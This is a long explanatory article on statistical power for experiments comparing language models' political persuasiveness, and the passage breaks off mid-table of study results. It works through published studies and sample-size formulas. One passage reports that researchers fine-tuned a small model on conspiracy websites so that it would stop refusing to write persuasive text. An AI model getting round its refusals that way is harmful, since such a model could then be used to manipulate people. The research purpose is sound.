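# Statistical power and sample size in comparisons of how persuasive language models are

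## Measuring and comparing the persuasiveness of language models

Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model's persuasiveness is how far, on average, people move towards a position after reading a message from the model or talking with it. Researchers measure this with randomised experiments, mostly on political questions such as immigration or the minimum wage. These experiments leave little doubt that models can change people's opinions, but it is much harder to establish which model is most persuasive, and some practical decisions depend on the answer.

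Developers face some of those decisions. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) point out in *DeliberationBench* that a model with undue influence over its users can damage its developer's reputation and raises legal questions, for instance under the European Union's rules against harmful manipulation. A company deciding whether a new model needs extra safeguards will want to know whether the model is more persuasive than the previous one.

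Governments also worry about who gets to use persuasive AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a study with authors from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) describe two possibilities. If larger models persuade better, the advantage goes to whoever controls the largest models. If specialised training matters more, someone with a small model on a laptop could produce effective propaganda. A regulator would watch large computing projects in the first case and training methods in the second, and finding out which case holds requires comparing models.

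Researchers also rely on rankings. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, picked Claude Opus 4.6 for an experiment on charitable giving because it had performed best in their earlier studies. The risk report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a strong positive correlation between a model's general capability and its success at persuasion. This claim can be no more reliable than the measurements of the differences between models.

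In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a review for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) calls it "surprisingly difficult to know" how persuasive today's systems are. Linch judges that people understand this ability substantially worse than AI's abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Part of the difficulty is that published experiments lag behind new models. According to Linch, until June 2026 they covered only models from 2024 and 2025.

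### The standard experiment

Most of the large experiments follow the same plan. Researchers recruit adults through an online panel and ask them how far they agree with a policy statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person to a group, called an arm. One arm talks to model A, another talks to model B, and a control arm receives no persuasion. Afterwards, everyone rates the same statement again.

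The 2025 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues included 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers told the language model which side to argue. Conversations with the model could run from two to ten turns and lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

One point on the 0–100 scale is called a percentage point (pp). A model's persuasive effect is the mean final attitude in its arm minus the mean final attitude in the control group, scored so that higher numbers mean more agreement with the side the model argues for. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) compares a shift of about ten points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and walking out lukewarm about it.

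The control group is needed because people's answers change even without treatment. People reconsider, get tired, or click a slightly different spot the second time. Random assignment ensures that the arms differ only by chance before treatment, so any gap larger than chance would produce must come from the treatment or from people dropping out at different rates, which is discussed below.

The details vary, and they affect the numbers:

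- **Format.** Some arms read a fixed text instead of chatting. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% further than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the gain was 52%.
- **Control group.** In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had the control group chat with an AI about a neutral topic, which removes whatever effect comes from chatting with a machine as such.
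- **Outcome.** The same study averaged three 0–100 questions. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, instead used a five-point scale and converted it to support or no support, so their main results are shares of people and not points of attitude.
- **Instructions.** Hewitt and colleagues did not tell their models to persuade anyone. Participants simply discussed a policy with them.

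If one model has an effect of 9 percentage points in one experiment and another model has an effect of 12 points in a different experiment, that is weak evidence that the second model is more persuasive. A fair comparison tests both models in the same experiment and randomly assigns participants to talk to one or the other.

### An example with two models

Suppose 3,000 people take part in an experiment, with 1,000 in each of three arms. At the end, the mean attitude is 50 in the control group, 60 among people who talked to model A, and 58 among people who talked to model B. Relative to the control group, the persuasive effects are 10 pp for model A and 8 pp for model B, so the between-model difference is 2 pp.

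Individuals scatter widely around these averages. The **standard deviation** measures that scatter; put it at 20 points, which for a bell-shaped distribution means that about two thirds of people land within 20 points of where one would expect them. (Researchers can predict part of a person's final answer from the first one. The 20 points here are the residual standard deviation, the scatter that remains after that prediction.)

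Because of the scatter, another 1,000 people would have given a slightly different average. The **standard error** is the typical size of that chance variation. For one arm, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, which is 20/√1,000, or 0.63 pp. The difference between two arms includes chance variation from both, so its standard error is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, √(0.63² + 0.63²), or 0.89 pp.

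A **95% confidence interval** runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Here that is 1.75 pp each way:

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect of A | 10 pp | 8.25 to 11.75 |
| Persuasive effect of B | 8 pp | 6.25 to 9.75 |
| Difference, A minus B | 2 pp | 0.25 to 3.75 |

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is the share of intervals that would contain the true value if researchers repeated the experiment many times and all the assumptions held. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common mistakes, including the claim that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

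The **p-value** is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, if A and B were equally persuasive and every other assumption held. The observed gap is 2.24 standard errors, so the p-value is about 0.025, or one in forty. By convention, researchers call a result **statistically significant** when the p-value is 0.05 or less. The p-value is not the probability that the models are equally persuasive. A significant difference is also not necessarily important, because with enough people even a trivial difference will be significant.

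**Power**, which researchers calculate when planning a study, is the probability that the study will find a significant difference if a true difference of a stated size exists. If A really is 2 pp better than B, a study with 1,000 people per arm has 61% power, so about four in ten such studies would miss the difference. The **minimum detectable effect** is the smallest true difference that the design would detect with a given power, usually 80%. It is about 2.8 standard errors, which is 2.5 pp here.

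### Why a ranking is harder than an effect

Now run the same example with only 100 people per arm.

| People per arm | Power to show that A persuades (true effect 10 pp) | Power to show that A beats B (true difference 2 pp) | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94% | 11% | 7.9 pp |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 61% | 2.5 pp |

The small study is a sound test of whether a model persuades people, but it is nearly useless for testing which model persuades better. The standard error is the same for both questions, but the difference between models is one-fifth the size of a single model's effect. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, detecting that difference takes 25 times as many people.

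The published numbers are similar to the invented ones. In the last of their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated effects of 8.62 to 11.76 pp for four advanced models. Models instructed to persuade typically have conversational effects of roughly 8 to 12 pp, although the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues found a higher average of nearly 14 pp. The gaps between models are far smaller. GPT-4o in its March 2025 version beat GPT-4.5 by 1.25 pp (p = 0.004). The researchers considered a gap of 3.50 pp between two versions of GPT-4o large enough to be a major finding. Most differences of interest are between zero and about three points.

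In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 people talk to one of six models about one of twelve topics, with a quarter of the participants in a control condition. The conversations clearly shifted opinions, but the researchers found no significant differences between models after adjusting for the number of tests, and they describe the results as "strikingly similar". However, they tested for differences topic by topic, which leaves about 43 people per model on each topic (by simple division, not a figure from the paper). Each topic covered several proposals, which gives the tests somewhat more statistical power than a single question would, but groups of that size could still easily miss gaps of two or three points. The six models may well be equally influential, but this experiment was unlikely to detect differences between them unless those differences were large.

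There is a reasonable case for ignoring a difference so small that detecting it takes thousands of participants. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people a message reaches tends to vary far more than its persuasiveness per exposure, and Simon argues that getting people's attention is the difficult part. For a campaign manager choosing between two chatbots, a difference of 2 percentage points may matter less than price. The case is weaker for anyone tracking a trend, because a tester who cannot detect individual gains will notice the trend late. On a base of 10 percentage points, a gain of 2 points makes a model a fifth more persuasive, and a few such gains in a row would add up to a considerable change.

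### Overlapping intervals and shared control groups

Two models can differ significantly in persuasiveness even when the confidence intervals for their effects overlap. In the invented example, the difference between A and B is significant, although their intervals overlap from 8.25 to 9.75. Many readers who saw these intervals on a chart would wrongly conclude that the models are tied.

Two 95% confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is significant. Here, the intervals separate completely only if the estimates are at least 3.5 pp apart, the sum of the two half-widths, but a difference of 1.75 pp is enough for significance. Greenland and colleagues give an example with two unrelated groups, where intervals of 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap but the test of the difference yields p = 0.03. If two 95% intervals do not overlap, however, the difference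 is significant.

A related mistake is to conclude that A differs from B because A's effect is significant and B's is not. Greenland and colleagues imagine two trials with the same estimated effect of 3 but standard errors of 2 and 1. The p-values are 0.13 and 0.003, so only the second result is significant, even though the estimated effects are the same. Similarly, a model tested on few people can have a non-significant effect when an identical model tested on many people has a significant one.

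The control group adds a further complication, because both effects in the example use the same one. Suppose that by bad luck the control group had ended at 49 instead of 50. Both models would then look one point more persuasive, at 11 pp and 9 pp, and the difference between them would still be 2 pp. The control mean cancels:

(A − control) − (B − control) = A − B

Chance variation in the control group makes every model look better or worse together, so it doesn't affect which model is ahead. Combining the two published effects, each with a standard error of 0.89 pp, as if they came from separate experiments counts that variation twice. This raises the standard error of the difference to 1.26 pp and the p-value to 0.11, so a significant difference no longer appears significant.

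*Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control* (Kudenchuk and Hallstrom, 2008) gives the correlation that a shared control group creates between two treatment effects. It is 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the size of the control group relative to each treatment group, so it is 0.5 when all groups are equally large. Kudenchuk and Hallstrom noticed the problem in a heart-failure trial in which a drug and an implanted device seemed to work well or badly in the same subgroups of patients, although their overall results were very different. They suspected chance variation among the control patients. By the same logic, if every model in an experiment looks unusually persuasive on one issue, the control group for that issue is the first thing to check.

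Accounting for the correlation between effects measured against the same control group can change whether two models appear to differ. On immigration, Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 raised the share of supporters by 22.4 percentage points (interval 19.8 to 25.1) and Grok 4 by 18.8 (16.2 to 21.4). The intervals overlap, and treating the two effects as independent gives a p-value of about 0.06. But the placebo group was about twice the size of each model's group, which implies a correlation of about one third, and allowing for it lowers the p-value to about 0.02. Both p-values are rough calculations from the published intervals, not results from the paper, and they concern the widest gap among four models, which chance tends to exaggerate.

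Researchers who have the original data can avoid the correction by comparing the two arms directly. Hackenburg and colleagues did this for the two versions of GPT-4o and estimated a difference of 3.50 pp, whereas subtracting one published effect from the other gives 3.14 pp, so even the estimate can shift a little with the analysis. Direct comparison also helps with dropout. In the first study by Chen and colleagues, final answers were missing for 0.25% of the placebo group but for 1.4% to 2.0% of each chatbot group. People who quit a conversation may differ from people who sit through a video, and that imbalance affects a comparison with placebo more than a comparison between two chatbots.

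In a medical trial that tests several treatments against one control group, a sample large enough to compare each treatment with the control group can be much too small to rank the treatments. The main analyses in one large prostate cancer trial compare each treatment with the control group. *Issues in applying multi-arm multi-stage methodology to a clinical trial* describes a plan to also compare the treatments that beat the control group with each other, but notes that power for those comparisons is limited.

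## How many participants it takes to tell two models apart

Before recruiting anyone, researchers can calculate how many participants an experiment needs. The calculation requires four numbers: the smallest difference between models they want to detect, the residual standard deviation, the significance threshold and the power.

### The formula

Here δ is the difference, σ is the residual standard deviation and *n* is the number of people in each arm. The sample size follows in five steps.

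1. The standard error of the difference between two arms of *n* people is σ√(2/*n*).
2. At the usual threshold, an estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The 1.96 is written z₁₋α/2, where α is the accepted rate of false positives (5%), divided between the two ends of the bell curve.
3. Even if the true difference is δ, chance will pull some estimates below the threshold. In a bell curve, 80% of values lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the centre. For 80% power, δ therefore has to sit 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. The 0.84 is written z₁₋β, where β is the probability of missing a true difference (20%).
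4. So δ has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, or (z₁₋α/2 + z₁₋β) × σ√(2/*n*).
5. Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives

*n* per arm = 2(z₁₋α/2 + z₁₋β)²σ²/δ²

The terms before σ² come to 15.7 at 80% power. Raising power to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and brings them to 21.0, which requires about a third more participants.

Halving δ quadruples the required sample, because the formula divides by δ squared. It also multiplies by σ squared, so a poor guess at the standard deviation, σ, can make the planned sample much too small. If σ is 20 points instead of 16, the experiment needs 56% more people.

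### A realistic standard deviation

The invented example with models A and B used a standard deviation of 20 points. Papers rarely state the real figure, but readers can calculate it from a comparison's standard error and the size of both arms by reversing the first step.

In the last of the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 2,686 people talked to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and 2,625 to GPT-4.5. The models' effects differed by about 1.3 pp (p = 0.004). That p-value corresponds to a difference 2.88 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 1.3/2.88, or 0.45 pp. For arms of different sizes, the standard error is σ√(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂). The square root here is 0.0274, so σ is about 16 pp.

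The paper's supplementary tables list a difference of 1.26 pp with a standard error of 0.44, which gives a similar σ of 16.0. The same calculation gives 15.7 for the comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o and 15.8 for GPT-4o against Grok-3. Comparisons from the first conversation in the first experiment give 17 to 18. For an experiment of this kind, 16 is a reasonable planning value and 18 a cautious one. Using 18 would raise every sample size below by about a quarter.

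These figures depend on how the researchers measured attitudes. They averaged each person's answers to three questions and adjusted for the attitude that person held before the conversation. An experiment with one question and no adjustment would have more variable results and need more participants.

With σ = 16, the formula gives these sample sizes (rounded):

| True difference | People per arm, 80% power | People per arm, 90% power | Total for 19 models, 80% power |
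|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pp | 160 | 220 | 3,100 |
| 3.5 pp | 330 | 440 | 6,200 |
| 2 pp | 1,000 | 1,350 | 19,000 |
| 1 pp | 4,000 | 5,400 | 76,000 |
| 0.5 pp | 16,000 | 21,500 | 305,000 |

As a rough rule, the number of people needed in each arm for 80% power is about 4,000 divided by the square of the difference between the two models in points.

A modest study can detect a gap as large as the 3.5 pp between the two versions of GPT-4o. Reliably detecting the 1.26 pp gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 takes about 2,500 people per arm, and the experiment had only slightly more than that.

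Comparing 19 models with 80% power to detect a 1 percentage point difference between any given pair takes about 76,000 participants, before correcting for the 171 possible pairs. Hackenburg and colleagues had about that many in their 2025 experiments, but they spread them over three experiments and many conditions, and the two smallest models each had fewer than 700.

The table assumes arms of equal size. Extra people in one arm only partly make up for a shortage in the other. In the comparison of the standard version of Grok-3 with GPT-4o, 974 people talked to Grok-3 and 2,686 to GPT-4o, which made it about as precise as a comparison with 1,430 people in each arm. The table also counts only people who finish, so researchers have to recruit more than it lists.

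### When an effect is smaller than half a point

Some questions about persuasion need samples as large as those at the bottom of the table, or larger. One is whether a model persuades people better when it knows something about them. Some researchers warn that such personalization is a powerful tool for manipulation, while others have found little or no effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three forms of personalization. In the simplest, the prompt contained the person's initial attitude and their written reasons for it. In another, the researchers trained models on conversations that included this information, along with details such as age and party. In the third, a separate model, called a reward model, received the personal details, scored a dozen or more candidate replies for persuasiveness, and sent the highest-scoring one.

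Across all methods and experiments, personalization raised the persuasive effect by 0.43 pp (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), from 8.5 pp. A study needs about 21,700 people per arm, or more than 43,000 in total, to detect a true effect of that size with 80% power. The published estimate uses about 92,000 conversations, and some people took part in more than one. A study with 1,000 people per arm would have a 9% chance of detecting the effect, only slightly above the 5% chance of reporting an effect if there were none.

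The pooled figure combines 11 estimates, which range from −0.20 to +0.94 pp, and four of them are significant. The estimates vary about as much as they would by chance if the true effect were 0.43 pp every time. A standard test for differences between them gives a p-value of 0.44 (calculated from the published estimates, not reported in the paper). Chance could therefore explain contrasts like the one in the second experiment, where personalization added 0.89 pp to open-source models with a reward model but only 0.02 pp to the same models after fine-tuning on persuasive conversations. However, the test would miss modest differences, so some methods may still work better than others.

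If an experimenter lets only one model personalize, the gap between the two models probably changes by less than a percentage point. That is tolerable when the gap is 3.5 percentage points, but not when it is 1.

### Why interactions need even more people

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a certain prompt helps model A more than model B. Statisticians call this an interaction. Measuring it takes four groups, because people must talk to each model both with and without the prompt. The interaction is the effect of the prompt on A minus its effect on B:

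(A with prompt − A without) − (B with prompt − B without)

With 4,000 people split evenly into four groups and σ = 16, a researcher can compare the two models overall by pooling the groups into two sets of 2,000. The standard error of this main effect is 16√(2/2,000), or 0.51 pp. The interaction involves four averages of 1,000 people each, so its standard error is 16√(4/1,000), or 1.01 pp. Because the standard error is twice as large, detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size.

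But interactions are often smaller than main effects. If a prompt adds 3 pp to one model and 1.8 pp to another, its average effect is 2.4 pp and the interaction is 1.2 pp. Detecting an interaction half the size of the main effect takes 16 times as many people as detecting the main effect, because an interaction of equal size already takes four times as many and halving the size quadruples that.

In the second of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested open-source Llama models with a reward model, with fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, with both, and with neither, using about 19,300 people in total. The standard error was 0.22 pp for the main effect of each method and twice that, 0.44 pp, for the interaction. The reward model added 2.32 pp. The estimated interaction was −0.26 pp, with an interval from −1.11 to 0.60, so the effect of combining the methods could be about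 a point smaller than the sum of their separate effects, or about half a point larger.

An interaction needs an even larger sample when the groups are unequal. In the third experiment, the model used one of eight prompts in each conversation. The most effective prompt overall told it to focus on facts and evidence, and only an eighth of the conversations used it. If a share *q* of each model's conversations uses a prompt, an interaction needs 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)) times the sample of a main effect of the same size. This is 4 when *q* is one half and about 9 when *q* is one eighth. The published standard errors are consistent with this. The standard error is 0.30 pp for the overall difference between the two versions of GPT-4o and 0.90 pp for the interaction with the information prompt, which is three times as large and so would take nine times the sample to offset.

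The information prompt raised the persuasive effect of the older GPT-4o by 1.84 pp and that of the newer one by 3.55 pp. The difference between these increases, 1.71 pp, is the interaction. Its p-value is 0.056 in the supplementary table, although Hackenburg and colleagues describe it as significant at the 0.05 level in their methods section. More than 10,600 people took part in this comparison, but an experiment of that size would still miss a true interaction of 1.7 pp about half the time.

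The researchers tested twice whether the information prompt helps GPT-4.5 more than the older GPT-4o. The extra gain for GPT-4.5 was 2.53 pp in an experiment with 2,704 people (p = 0.14) and 3.15 pp in one with 10,518 (p < 0.001). The estimates are similar, but someone who saw only the smaller experiment might have reported that the prompt helps both models equally.

An interaction between model and prompt can also change which model ranks first. With the other seven prompts, the effect was 11.84 pp for the newer GPT-4o and 10.49 pp for GPT-4.5. With the information prompt, the effects were 15.37 and 15.51 pp, so GPT-4o's lead disappeared. But the gap changed by only about 1.5 pp, with a standard error of about 0.9 (calculated from the published estimates), so chance could explain the change. The experiment was large enough to rank the two models on average, but not to establish whether the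 ranking depends on the prompt.

### A power analysis with two wrong guesses

The calculations so far used a σ taken from finished experiments. Researchers planning a new kind of study have to guess σ, and their guesses can be wrong enough to matter.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on whether people resist a chatbot more when told that it is biased against their party. Each of 2,144 Americans had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to correct an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Beforehand, a quarter of the participants read nothing, a quarter read a general note about bias in AI, and the rest read a mild or a strong warning that ChatGPT leaned towards the other party.

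The researchers wanted 90% power to detect a difference of *d* = 0.15. The symbol *d* stands for a difference divided by the standard deviation, which allows comparisons between studies with different scales. They also assumed that what they knew about participants beforehand would explain half of the variation in final answers, written *R*² = 0.50. With these inputs, the formula becomes

*n* per arm = 2(z₁₋α/2 + z₁₋β)²(1 − *R*²)/*d*²

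and gives 467. DiGiuseppe and Robison used computer simulations instead and arrived at a target of 500 per arm.

In the finished study, *R*² was only 0.156. One likely reason is that only people who held the misconception at least moderately could take part, so their initial beliefs differed little and could not predict much. With this value, the formula gives nearly 790 people per arm, but the study had about 536. Its power to detect *d* = 0.15 was therefore about 76%, not 90%.

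The second guess was wrong in the other direction. The researchers chose *d* = 0.15 because it matched a reduction in persuasion of about 25%, based on a pilot study in which ChatGPT moved people by 0.91 points on a five-point scale. In the main study, ChatGPT moved the control group by 1.20 points. A 25% reduction, the effect the researchers cared about, was therefore larger than they had planned for, and the study had about 94% power to detect it.

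The strong warning reduced persuasion by 28% (interval 16% to 40%) and the mild one by 23% (9% to 35%). Both effects are significant, but the study is too small to show that the strong warning works better. Telling effects of 0.223 and 0.175 standard deviations apart with 80% power would take about 5,700 people per arm, more than ten times as many as took part. Ranking two models is difficult for the same reason.

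### Power for five groups is not power for each pair

Many comparisons of models have more than two arms, and standard software can calculate power for all of them together. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) used such a calculation to plan the five-group experiment in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*.

One study tested which stages of training make a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, more persuasive. The first version was trained on conspiracy websites, because the original model refused to write persuasive text on request. A second version was also trained on a collection of persuasive arguments. A third then went through preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of arguments on the same claim to favour the more persuasive one. Three groups of participants each read texts by one of these versions, a fourth read texts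 by GPT-4, and a fifth read a neutral sentence stating the issue.

The 835 participants each read ten texts on ten political issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico, and rated their agreement before and after each one. All the models' texts were tailored to the reader. The outcome was a person's average change across the ten issues, on the study's own scale:

| Text | People | Mean change | Standard deviation |
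|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 156 | 0.056 | 0.153 |
| Conspiracy training | 164 | 0.103 | 0.251 |
| + persuasive arguments | 175 | 0.178 | 0.257 |
| + preference optimization | 176 | 0.185 | 0.247 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 | 0.202 |

Training on persuasive arguments helped (*d* = 0.30, p = 0.006). Adding preference optimization made no significant difference (*d* = 0.03, p = 0.81), and GPT-4 did no better than the neutral sentence (*d* = −0.01, p = 0.94). A supplementary regression in the paper gives contrasts for the last two comparisons that do not fit the group means, so the simple comparisons are safer to rely on.

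Dalmiere and colleagues based their sample size on an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025), in which GPT-4, given personal information, had 81.2% higher odds of persuading people than a human opponent without it. They converted this result into *d* = 0.33 and then into *f* = 0.16, where *f* is the standard deviation of the true group means divided by the standard deviation of individuals. The software calculated that 95% power with five groups required 731 people, or about 146 per group.

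That 95% applies to the overall F-test, which checks whether the five means differ by more than chance would produce. The F-test does not identify which groups differ. If one model is very persuasive and another is useless, the test will usually be significant, even if two models in the middle can't be told apart. But all three of the study's hypotheses concerned particular pairs.

With 146 people per group, the smallest difference the study could detect between a single pair of models with 80% power is *d* = 0.33. If the standard deviation is 16 points, that is about 5 percentage points, which is larger than any gap between advanced models in the 2025 experiments. The true figure in points may be lower, because averaging ten issues per person reduces the standard deviation. To detect *d* = 0.33 in one pair with 95% power, the study would have needed about 240 people per group.

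Halving *d* to get *f* was a separate problem. This is correct for two equal groups, but with five groups *f* also depends on where the other three means lie. If two groups differ by 0.33 and the other three sit halfway between them, *f* is about 0.10, and even the overall test would need about 1,700 people instead of 731.

The weakness matters most for preference optimization. The 95% interval for its added benefit, calculated from the table above, runs from −0.046 to 0.059. The version trained on persuasive arguments beat the neutral sentence by 0.122. So preference optimization may have cut the model's persuasive effect by more than a third, raised it by nearly half, or done nothing. Dalmiere and colleagues write in their abstract that preference optimization "provided no additional benefit", but acknowledge in the discussion that a non-significant result does not establish equivalence.

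A useful gain could easily have gone unnoticed. With σ = 16 and about 175 people per group, a study would detect a gain of 2.32 pp only about a quarter of the time. The reward model in the 2025 experiments added that much to open-source models. It used a different technique, but it gives a sense of what extra training can achieve.

Small groups are a less convincing explanation for GPT-4's failure to beat a neutral sentence. In the 2025 experiments, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by about 6 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 16, a comparison between groups of this size would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time. The failure more likely came from the texts or the procedure, such as asking people to read ten arguments in a row.

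### Choosing the smallest difference worth detecting

Researchers have to use their own judgment to set δ, the smallest difference they would regret missing. Because δ is squared in the sample size formula, this choice affects the number of participants needed more than any other.

DiGiuseppe and Robison are unusually frank about their threshold: "We have no scientific justification for this number." They chose a 25% reduction because ChatGPT would still be very persuasive after losing a quarter of its effect, so they saw less need to detect smaller reductions. This argument is defensible, and a threshold stated as a share of the persuasive effect is easier to judge than *d* = 0.15 alone. The arbitrariness did little harm because both warnings had clear effects. If the study had found no effect, it could not have ruled out a 15% reduction, and readers would have had to ask whether a reduction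 of that size matters.

Many researchers take δ from an earlier study instead, as Dalmiere and colleagues did. This works only if the earlier study measured the same kind of difference. A comparison of personalized GPT-4 with a human opponent is a poor guide to the gap between two training stages of one small model, or even to the effect of personalization. Hackenburg and colleagues found a personalization effect of 0.43 percentage points, or about 0.03 standard deviations. That is roughly a twelfth of the assumed 0.33, so detecting it would take about 150 times as many people.

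Planning a sample size around the largest gap on record is also risky, because the experiment is likely to miss much smaller ones. An experiment with 330 people per arm has 80% power to detect a difference of 3.5 pp, like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o. But it would detect a difference of 1.26 pp, like the one between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, only 17% of the time.

In practice, the budget often determines the sample size. A team that can afford 500 people per arm can detect differences of about 2.8 pp or more. Such a study is fine as long as the team reports that limit and does not present smaller differences as ties.

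The best starting point is the decision the result will inform. Suppose a developer would add safeguards to a new model if it were a fifth more persuasive than the old one. If the old model moves people by 10 pp, δ is 2 pp, and the test needs about 1,000 people per arm. Missing a dangerous increase may be worse than a false alarm, in which case 90% power and 1,350 people per arm make more sense. A one-sided test, which checks only for an increase, would need about a fifth fewer people, but the developer couldn't use it to conclude that the new model is less persuasive. Someone tracking a slow trend, in which each new model gains about 1 pp, would need 4,000 people per arm for every comparison.

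## What the largest multi-model experiments could distinguish

Few experiments have come near the sample sizes in these calculations. Two projects led by Kobi Hackenburg came closest, one using single written messages and the other using conversations. Each involved tens of thousands of people, but its ability to distinguish two models depended on the number of participants per model.

### One message from one of 24 models

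In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger language models write more persuasive political messages. They compared 24 models in an experiment with 25,982 American adults in April and May 2024. They measured a model's size by its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. The smallest model, Pythia-70M, has 70 million. The largest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose developers keep the number secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion for both.

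The other 22 were open models that anyone can download. The researchers trained each of them on the same 10,000 examples of instructions and answers, so that differences in post-training would not affect the comparison. Every model then wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten issues, such as border restrictions and assisted suicide, for a total of 30 messages per model and 720 overall. The benchmark was ten messages by human writers that had proved persuasive in an earlier study.

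Each participant was randomly assigned one issue. On average, 75% read a message from a model, 5% read the human message and 20% read nothing. Everyone then answered four questions about the issue on a 0–100 scale.

The researchers sorted the models into four size groups and gave each group a quarter of the AI readers, regardless of how many models it contained. Each size group therefore had about 4,870 people (25,982 × 0.75 ÷ 4). That works out to about 350 people for each of the 14 small models, 810 for each of the six medium models, and 2,400 for each of the four largest. These are expected numbers, and the real ones differ slightly by chance. For example, eight of Pythia-70M's readers dropped out, or 2.17%, which implies that it had about 370.

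To work out what groups of this size can show, one needs the residual standard deviation, and here it was probably larger than 16 points. The researchers did not ask for people's attitudes before the message, so they could adjust only for party, ideology and political knowledge. In one of the later conversation experiments, initial attitudes explained about half of the remaining variation in final answers. Without them, the standard deviation would have been about 22 points instead of 15 (calculated from a published regression). With 22 as a rough guess for the American experiment, the smallest differences it could detect with 80% power are:

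| Models | People per model | People per message | Against Claude 3 Opus | Against a model of the same size group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 small (up to 7 billion parameters) | 350 | 12 | 3.5 pp | 4.7 pp |
| 6 medium (9 to 40 billion) | 810 | 27 | 2.5 pp | 3.1 pp |
| 2 large (about 70 billion) | 2,400 | 81 | 1.8 pp | 1.8 pp |
| GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus | 2,400 | 81 | 1.8 pp | 1.8 pp |

These figures cover only chance variation between people. Another set of messages from the same models would have given somewhat different results, which adds uncertainty.

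The experiment could easily distinguish Claude 3 Opus from the smallest models, some of which wrote incoherent or off-topic text. The trend the researchers fitted across all sizes puts Pythia-70M about 10 percentage points behind a model with 300 billion parameters, a gap of roughly eight standard errors.

The comparisons with mid-sized models are much less clear. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, and Llama-2-13B performed similarly. But Qwen1.5-7B had only about 350 readers. A comparison of this size would detect a true 2 pp advantage for Claude 3 Opus only about 35% of the time, and a 3 pp advantage 66% of the time. The result rules out a very large advantage for Claude, but not a smaller one that many people would still care about.

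*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest models as "only slightly more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The preprint said "barely more persuasive", but the journal version's wording fits the precision of the experiment better.

No model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages either. About 1,300 people read the human messages, which was enough to detect a difference of about 2.1 percentage points between those messages and one of the four largest models.

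With an equal split, each of the 24 models would have had about 810 readers, and the experiment could have detected a difference of about 3.1 pp between any two. The actual split was better for comparing the four largest models and worse for almost all other comparisons. Of the 276 pairs, 91 are between two small models, for which the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of nearly 5 pp or more. The uneven split is reasonable for researchers who mainly want to estimate a trend across sizes, because every model contributes to the trend even if its own estimate is imprecise, but it is a problem for readers who use the same data to rank individual models.

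The team's pilot study had a similar limitation. The researchers compared four versions of Llama-2-7B, three trained on different public datasets and one trained by its developer, Meta. They found no significant differences and concluded that the choice of dataset has a limited effect. The pilot's 2,325 participants included a control group, so each version had fewer than about 580 readers. With a standard deviation of 22, the study could easily have missed differences below about 3.6 pp.

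### Three studies of conversations

The conversation experiments took place between December 2024 and May 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three studies:

- **Study 1** compared 13 models on ten issues. Participants also had a second conversation, always with GPT-4o, on a wider range of issues. The researchers used both sets of conversations to train models to persuade.
- **Study 2** tested that training on two Llama models, and also included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. It covered 697 issues.
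- **Study 3** compared GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and two versions of GPT-4o on the same 697 issues.

The paper counts 19 models in total and compares 17 of them without any special training for persuasion. These are the results of the first conversation in study 1, with each effect measured against the control group:

| Model | People | Persuasive effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4,382 | 8.70 pp | 0.31 |
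| Qwen1.5-72B-chat | 1,071 | 8.68 pp | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 6,686 | 8.43 pp | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,090 | 7.95 pp | 0.59 |
| Qwen1.5-110B-chat | 1,173 | 7.73 pp | 0.52 |
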